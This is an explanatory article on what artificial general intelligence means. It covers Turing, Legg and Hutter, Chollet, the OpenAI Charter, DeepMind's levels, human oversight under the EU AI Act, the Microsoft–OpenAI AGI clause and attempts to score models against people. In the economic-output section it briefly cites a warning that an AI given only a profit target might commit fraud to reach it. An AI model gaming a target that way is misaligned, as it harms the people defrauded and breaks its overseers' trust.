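# Artificial general intelligence and human oversight: what AGI means, what AI learns from people, and how people can stay in charge

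## Background: general-purpose machines, how they are trained, and what oversight means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human cognition across intellectual tasks, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. For most of the field's history, AGI was a distant aim and the AI people used did one kind of job. But language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, now answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little help. Their spread has made the old concern of human oversight more important. Human oversight is people's ability and authority to understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system.

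Whether AGI already exists depends on how AGI is defined, and people who announce its arrival often don't define it. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, which prompted the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

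Such announcements raise two further questions. The first is how far AI depends on human cognition, given that a language model starts from human writing but can later improve against automatic checks. The second is whether people must stay in charge of these systems, and whether they can. OpenAI's own leaders treat control as unsettled. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in November 2026 Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Even if AI is built from human thought, it would take a separate argument to show that it must remain under human direction.

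### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI system does one kind of task. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays at a level very few people reach, and it does nothing else. ChatGPT is a general-purpose system that can summarise a contract, find a fault in a program and explain a poem. One practical sign of narrowness, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023), is that when the task changes a little, people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it works well again.

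Some systems are hard to classify as narrow or general. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives predicting protein structures as an example of a narrow task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, counts recent models of biological molecules as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to related work such as predicting how proteins interact. Generality seems to be a matter of degree, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade it in steps in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

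Breadth is also different from quality, since a system can do many tasks badly. *Levels of AGI*, a scheme that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, therefore uses two scales. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces these definitions. The upper levels of the performance scale, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set them out, run from the 50th percentile of skilled adults through the 90th and 99th to a level above every human. AlphaGo is near the top of that scale but is narrow. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but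 barely articulate.

AGI and superintelligence both require breadth, but superintelligence also requires a much higher level of ability. It is AI that far exceeds the best humans across most or all intellectual tasks. Everyday usage no longer keeps the two terms distinct. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now talk about AGI mean superintelligence. The confusion matters for any argument about control, because a supervisor can at least hope to follow the work of a machine about as able as a person, but may have no way to tell good work from bad if the machine is far more able.

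### The goal and its name

The ambition is much older than the term. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a game, because he thought nobody should settle the question by polling how people use the words. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

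The paper closes with a plan for building such a machine. Turing estimated that about sixty people might write the program by hand in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. He thought it would be quicker to write a simple "child machine" and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. He noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the machine, a difficulty that overseers of AI still face. Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", which is close to what AGI means today.

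Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought support for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Its topics included language, abstraction, networks of artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves. The researchers asked for ten people and two months, and thought they would probably make a significant advance on one or more of these problems.

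Confidence stayed high for some time. Muehlhauser (2016) traced early forecasts to their original texts and found that Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Superintelligence was also an early idea. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would appear within the twentieth century. But later writers have exaggerated this confidence. Minsky denied making one of the most quoted forecasts, a promise in a 1970 magazine article that machines would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. And in a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 percent of those who answered expected machines to take more than fifty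 years to reach the level of an adult human.

Muehlhauser recounts that during the 1970s the field moved away from general problem-solving, which had proved very hard, and towards "expert systems", programs that each did one specialised job. These programs made money, and one called R1, which configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Narrow AI had become the norm, so people who still wanted general AI needed a separate term for it.

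The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud feared that fully automated arms production would destabilise relations between rival states. He used the term for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "industrial or military operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Such a system qualifies if it can take a person's place in running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, even if it does not resemble a brain and is not conscious. Gubrud also argued that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability, because a computer does not tire, has immediate access to databases, and can be copied without a twenty-year education.

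Shane Legg, an AI researcher, came up with the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI under the provisional title *Real AI*. That title seemed too controversial, and Legg suggested the phrase in reply to an email asking friends for something better. Goertzel dates this to around 2002, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, dates it to 2001. In *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin then gave the name to a body of research that, they wrote, had never had one. Unlike Gubrud's definition, theirs stressed the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created. A machine could therefore meet only one of the two definitions,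 and many more have followed.

### How developers make a current system

Developers today also teach their machines instead of writing out everything the machines should know. The machine is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to reduce the network's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as a series of stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-made data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model broad knowledge but little sense of what a user wants. Developers then train it on human judgements, rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. In further reinforcement learning, the model tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever earns a higher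 score, which can be done without a person judging each answer. In mathematics and programming, the score can be a verifiable reward, which is computed by an automatic check such as running the model's code against a set of tests. The stages overlap, and developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The usual order fits Turing's point about rewards, because a score carries little information and is more useful once the model has already learned a great deal from data.

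A model by itself turns an input into an output. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal. Developers build one by adding software, called scaffolding, that gives a model access to things like a memory, a web browser and a computer on which it can run commands. If a user asks an agent to repair a faulty program, the model proposes a first step, perhaps running the program to see where it fails. The scaffolding carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which uses it to propose the next step. This loop continues until the program works or the agent reaches some limit. The user may see only the request and the finished repair, which is much of an agent's appeal but also why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

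### The four powers of oversight

Human oversight is the ability to understand, monitor, correct and stop a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) centres its definition on monitoring and intervention, and adds that nobody can intervene well without both the understanding to recognise when action is necessary and the control to carry it out. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, published online by the European Commission, similarly requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

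Gaube and colleagues use the example of a hospital tool that scans images of the head for bleeding. Understanding the tool means knowing which kinds of bleed it tends to miss. Monitoring can mean having a senior radiologist audit diagnoses, or a safety officer watch for a gradual decline in accuracy. The radiologist corrects the system by changing a wrong diagnosis, and someone at the hospital must be able to stop it by taking it out of service. These powers depend on one another, and a stop button is of little use to someone who cannot tell that anything is wrong or is not allowed to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility for preventing harm but no real ability to prevent it creates an illusion of control. The definition of oversight should therefore include authority as well as the four powers.

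Oversight also differs depending on when it happens. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) observes that the term usually refers to people who watch over a system while it runs, and Article 14 likewise concerns systems in use. (The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, until December 2027 for one group of systems, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.) People who oversee a system in use mostly deal with single cases, such as one patient's scan. During development, people oversee the system itself by choosing its data and deciding what training will reward. They can correct it by retraining it, and stop it by halting a training run or not releasing the result.

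A hospital needs both kinds of oversight. A radiologist can overrule the same mistake a hundred times without making the tool less likely to repeat it, and a developer cannot foresee every patient. Gaube and colleagues therefore place a "systemic" layer of oversight above the real-time one. In this layer, developers follow the tool's results over many cases and redesign or retrain it when they find a pattern. They can continue this work after release only if they still control the model, and they lose that control once they publish its weights for anyone to download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall such an open-weight model, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

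## How AGI is defined

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how they judge a machine. They may measure it against every problem a computer could generate, the work an economy pays for, or the abilities of people, or they may measure how efficiently it learns. The choice of definition has had legal consequences, because for several years some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

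### Performance across all environments

The broadest measure of intelligence comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine learning. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected definitions of intelligence from psychology and summarized what these had in common by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, including a person, a dog or a chess program. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward.

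One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one every time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and switch. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern, so they define an agent's intelligence by adding up its performance over all of them:

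$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\Upsilon$, a capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. Each $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The large sigma means to add up the products over every environment in $E$.

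The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth. Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should continue it with 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

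Specialised systems score badly on this measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, collects a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue is less intelligent than a very basic program that records how much reward each action has brought and usually repeats the best one, because the basic program gets a little reward in almost every environment. They do not know how well a person would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and some learning algorithms might score nearly as well.

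No point on this scale marks AGI. The maximum score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because $K$ cannot be computed. To confirm that a program is the shortest description of an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which programs will run forever. A practical test can therefore only sample some environments and estimate their complexity. Legg and Hutter accept this limit and would rather improve the tests than weaken the definition. They point out that mathematicians have a precise definition of a random sequence even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

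The measure leaves people out. This makes it suitable for comparing any two machines, but of little help in predicting which jobs a machine could do. It also ignores how much computing power an agent needs, so one that needs a warehouse of computers can score as well as one that runs on a phone. The weights are also disputed, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Preferring simple explanations may be a good way to guess, but it does not follow that simple environments matter most. A hospital is a very complex environment, and most people would care more about how a machine performs there than in a coin game. Universal intelligence has been used mainly in theory, and Legg himself now describes AGI by comparing machines with people.

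### Efficiency in learning new skills

An agent can do well on Legg and Hutter's measure because it learns quickly or because its designers built in a lot of knowledge. François Chollet, another AI researcher, thinks only learning should count. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is the practice or data it has had since. Generalising is difficult when the tasks are very different from anything the system has met before. If two systems reach the same skill at the same unfamiliar task, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent.

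Chollet discounts practice because developers can use it to raise a system's skill. He argues that with unlimited built-in knowledge or experience, a system can be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still have almost no ability to generalise. Suppose a card game program contains a stored answer for every possible position. It plays perfectly, but if somebody changes one rule, the stored answers may be worthless and the developers will have to compute them again. Chollet calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence", and a test of skill alone cannot distinguish a system that learns quickly from one that stores many answers.

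Legg and Hutter discuss a similar problem when they consider whether a young child, who learns quickly, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more. They mostly favor learning. In their view, solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while solving it eventually may take little intelligence, because trying a vast number of possible answers might be enough. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, argues on similar grounds that current systems are not general. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn much better.

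Under Chollet's definition, a machine succeeds if it can learn unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people who start with similar knowledge. His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, warns that this approach may be too strict because it could end up measuring an aptitude for one class of puzzle. It also warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems easily meet them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet written as a dialogue, raises a more basic doubt about whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

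Defining AGI by learning efficiency also leaves out the results that many people want from it. If a system needs millions of scans to learn to detect a cancer that a medical student can recognise after a few hundred, the student is the better learner. But the system can still detect the cancer, and patients have little reason to care how many scans it needed.

### Economic output

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI by results, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had earlier proposed an "employment test", which machines would pass if they could do the jobs that people do for pay. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes it as a replacement for the Turing test. This approach is appealing because the economy supplies a long list of tasks and a rough measure of how much each one matters.

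*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that set out the scheme of levels, supports the Charter definition's focus on what a system can do rather than how it works. But it points out that some abilities, including artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear price. It also objects that a system produces economic value only once somebody uses it, and there may be legal, ethical or social reasons not to. For example, a machine might be able to argue a case as well as a good barrister in a country that does not allow machines in court. Morris and colleagues would judge the machine by its potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

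The Charter's wording is also ambiguous. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and these measures differ because some work pays far better than other work. Cooking, nursing and building are all economically valuable, so a strict reading would require robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI intended this, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. Economic value also changes over time. If machines make a task very cheap, it will count for less in any measure based on price.

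OpenAI has also described AGI without referring directly to work. A page on its website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, set out its principles again in *Our principles*. He repeated the mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity but did not define AGI.

A narrower economic test would be easier to score. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn this into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues like the idea of a long, realistic task, but they warn that making profit the only target could lead to misalignment. For example, a system might commit fraud to reach the target.

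### Breadth and depth against people

Morris and colleagues measure AI systems against people. Their levels combine performance with generality, and the table shows how they rated some well-known systems in September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | No AI involved | Calculator software | People doing online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
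| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None (this would be superintelligence) |

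The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so they are more demanding than they may look. To reach the 50th percentile in written English, a system has to match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI must do this well at most cognitive tasks. It does not need a body, but it must be able to learn new skills and recognise when to ask a person for help, which Morris and colleagues treat as prerequisites for generality. They rated the chatbots of 2023 Emerging overall because they thought these systems were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks.

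The levels make it easier to compare other definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do so many kinds of task, and Morris and colleagues place that definition at the Emerging level. They place Legg's definition at Competent and the OpenAI Charter's at Exceptional. Some of the disagreement about whether AGI exists is therefore about which level should count as AGI. However, the scheme does not specify which tasks count as "most cognitive tasks", and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rate systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks.

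"Most" also leaves room for serious gaps, and Legg has since described a test for finding them. In the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), he distinguished "minimal AGI" from "full AGI". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as composing symphonies or developing new scientific theories, and superintelligence lies beyond it. To show that a system is minimal AGI, Legg would first give it a comprehensive set of typical human tasks. If it passed them all, teams of people with access to every detail of the system would then spend months looking for a weak point. The search is a sensible addition because developers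 can prepare a system for any fixed list of tasks.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and others, reserves the term AGI for something closer to Legg's full AGI. At a 2025 event in Davos, he defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. By this standard, one serious gap disqualifies a system even if it is superhuman at everything else. *What is Artificial General Intelligence?*, DebateUS's collection of expert definitions, includes a transcript in which he explains that this standard is the only way to know whether a system is truly general. Legg, Hassabis and Google executive James Manyika used much the same definition in September 2026 when they launched a forum for essays on AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their launch essay described current systems as still failing at some basic tasks but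 predicted that these gaps would close soon. Legg also thought it was too early to say that AGI had arrived.

A definition of AGI that compares AI with humans depends on which humans it means. "Most people", "skilled adults" and "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have" set very different thresholds, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses another, a well-educated adult. An ordinary adult cannot translate Japanese or read an X-ray, so a system that matches ordinary adults at everything could still lack the specialist skills a hospital needs.

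### An example: office work without lasting memory

Suppose a company buys an AI system that drafts contracts, reconciles accounts and writes software better than nine out of ten of the professionals who do this work. It can follow complicated instructions and work alone all day, but it cannot retain what it learns. An employee who shows it how an unusual client wants its invoices has to explain everything again the next day, and still has to a year later.

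Legg and Hutter's measure would give this system a score but would not determine whether it is an AGI, because the scale has no threshold. The system would score lower than an identical one with a lasting memory, because it would lose reward in every environment where something it learned early on would have been useful later. Legg and Hutter show the same effect with much simpler programs, where one that takes its earlier actions into account outscores one that reacts only to what it currently observes. The system's skill at office work would hardly affect its score, because the measure gives complex environments such as an office very little weight.

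Chollet's definition gives a less clear result because it depends on whether temporary learning counts. If the system understands the client's rules after two examples on Monday, it has learned efficiently that day. But over a year it has received the same lesson hundreds of times and is no more skilled than before. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) measures efficiency by the energy a system uses up while learning, and it separates what a system is acquiring from what it has already acquired, so a system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency at that moment but still has intelligence. Chollet, by contrast, would give no credit for the stored office skills themselves.

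The system is most likely to count as AGI under the OpenAI Charter's definition. The company using it mainly cares whether the contracts are good, and it can work around the forgetting by loading a file of client instructions every morning. If the system can do enough other jobs this well, it outperforms people at most economically valuable work and is AGI. The Charter does not specify how much autonomy makes a system "highly autonomous", so someone could object that one needing a new briefing every day does not qualify.

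The system does not meet any version of the human standard for AGI. Its results at office work are at the Expert level, but Morris and colleagues would not count it as general, because it cannot keep a new skill. It is not minimal AGI either, since most adults can remember the next day what they have learned, and a team looking for weak points would find this one within two days. According to a forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, Hassabis considers continual learning one of the necessary breakthroughs. This means learning all the time, not only when developers carry out a new training run. Burnell and colleagues also include learning and memory among the faculties they expect AGI to have.

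### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

A court deciding whether the office system was AGI would first need to know which definition the parties had agreed on. Microsoft and OpenAI had a version of this problem for years because of a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the problem to their 2019 partnership, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The clause would have given OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it for as long as possible.

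The only public definition was the one in the Charter, and Willison argues that a contract needs something more concrete. In December 2024 the news outlet The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial definition in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This definition is more precise than the Charter's, but it has little to do with intelligence, since a narrow product that sold extremely well could meet it and a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away might never do so. It would also have left room for dispute, because someone would have had to estimate whether the systems were able to generate those profits.

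In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI (2025) announced this in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, which did not include a definition for the panel to apply. The new terms made the verdict less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. In February 2026, the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged.

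They dropped the arrangement two months later. OpenAI (2026) said in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and both Willison and the news site The Verge concluded that the clause no longer applied.

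The companies never tested the clause in a dispute, so nobody knows how a court or the panel would have interpreted it. Each revision reduced the role of the Charter's definition or made the decision less important. Although both companies had good lawyers and knew the technology in detail, they eventually preferred calendar dates and a payment cap, which they could apply without having to define intelligence.

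### The case against the concept

Some researchers think the problem with these definitions is the idea of AGI itself. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is not general, so nobody should use it as the model of generality. In their view, evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and understanding what they see. People seem general to themselves because they do not notice what they cannot do. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but writing a program that plays much better is now fairly easy. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

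Hassabis objected to this argument in December 2025, saying that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. No brain is good at everything, but Hassabis argues that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that under real conditions they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Hassabis means what a brain could do in principle and his critics mean what it can do in a lifetime. Being able to compute anything in principle is also not enough to make something generally intelligent, since an ordinary laptop could do the same with enough time and memory.

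Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call the intelligence general and do not want to tie progress to human performance.

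Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best systems to be specialists. With a fixed amount of energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them than one that spreads its effort over many. AlphaFold, for example, made dramatic progress on protein structures because its developers designed and trained it for that problem. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm is best for every problem, to argue that universal intelligence is unachievable. But the theorem applies when every possible problem counts equally, including those with no pattern to learn. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem does not rule out an agent that scores higher than others on it.

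The case for specialists is also a weaker objection to AGI than it looks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a single system can contain specialised parts and send each task to the right one. Morris and colleagues judge systems by their capabilities rather than their inner workings, so they could still count such a system as AGI. People who can use it for every task may not know or care how many specialised parts it contains.

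Superhuman adaptable intelligence covers tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", but Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what utility means, mentioning economic value and social agreement as possibilities. As with the Charter, someone has to decide which work matters. Other critics would give up the search for a single goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* recommends that researchers pursue several more specific goals, which they can justify separately.

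Human abilities are still a useful reference point, even if they are not general in any deep sense. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and he is right if the scale covers every possible kind of mind. Burnell and colleagues likewise accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that machines may have abilities that people lack. They still compare systems with people because a system that matched every human cognitive ability would be a historic milestone with many uses. Superhuman adaptable intelligence requires the same comparison, since nobody can tell whether a system exceeds people at a task without knowing how well people do it. The comparison also matters for oversight, because a hospital that wants a radiologist to check an AI system's diagnoses needs to know where the radiologist is still the better judge.

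## How AI is measured against human cognition, and whether AGI has arrived

Testing whether a machine matches people requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. Recent attempts to measure AGI differ in whom they compare machines with and how they combine the results. One group of researchers adapted psychologists' tests into a single score, and Google DeepMind proposed ranking AI systems within a large sample of adults. The ARC Prize Foundation gave people and machines the same unfamiliar games. The games provide the most evidence about current models, whose scores on them rose from almost nothing to the maximum during 2026.

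### A score built from ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at one memory task are usually good at others, psychologists classify memory as a broad ability that includes narrower ones.

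Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 percent of the total. A system that performs like a well-educated adult in all ten scores 100 percent and counts as AGI. Many of the tasks are simple, such as judging whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. The tasks for long-term memory storage include remembering the gist of a story and continuing to apply a user's correction without a reminder. The two models they scored did as follows.

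| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's scores add up to 57 (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3). They form a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some areas and below it in others. The table understates the strongest abilities because each can earn at most 10 points, and mathematics beyond the level of an educated adult adds nothing.

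Adding the scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90 percent, even though it might need a new briefing every morning like the office system described earlier. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is stricter. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean is zero. But this method is too sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5 had earned a single point for memory storage, its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 49 percent, while its ordinary total would have risen from 57 to 58. Which method is better depends on whether a mind can lose one ability completely and still be general, which is not a mathematical question.

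These scores are out of date. The project's website, also titled *A Definition of AGI*, gives results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models. Other people could update the table, because Hendrycks and colleagues published descriptions of tasks that anyone can assess by hand. The lack of a fixed list of questions makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two testers could choose different questions and get different scores.

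### A profile of percentiles

Burnell and colleagues, who published a DeepMind framework in March 2026, thought that earlier efforts, including the one just described, covered too little of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance. They also list ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues would still measure it.

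Their procedure starts with a range of tasks for each faculty. Evaluators should keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. For each faculty, the evaluators then calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

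The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no total. If a system were at the 98th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning, the profile would show both. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median in any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. The true share must be larger because human abilities tend to go together, but most people would still be below the median in at least one faculty. A machine above the median in all ten would be more evenly capable than the typical person in the sample.

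The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones. Burnell and colleagues did not think existing tests were good enough to produce real profiles, and they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests. The contest covered the faculties with the largest gaps in testing, which were learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They promised to name the winners on June 1, 2026. Even with good tests, a profile still requires the large human sample.

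Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people use. They acknowledge that better software around a model can then make the model seem more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. On ARC-AGI-3, differences in this software changed some scores by tens of percentage points.

### Games without instructions

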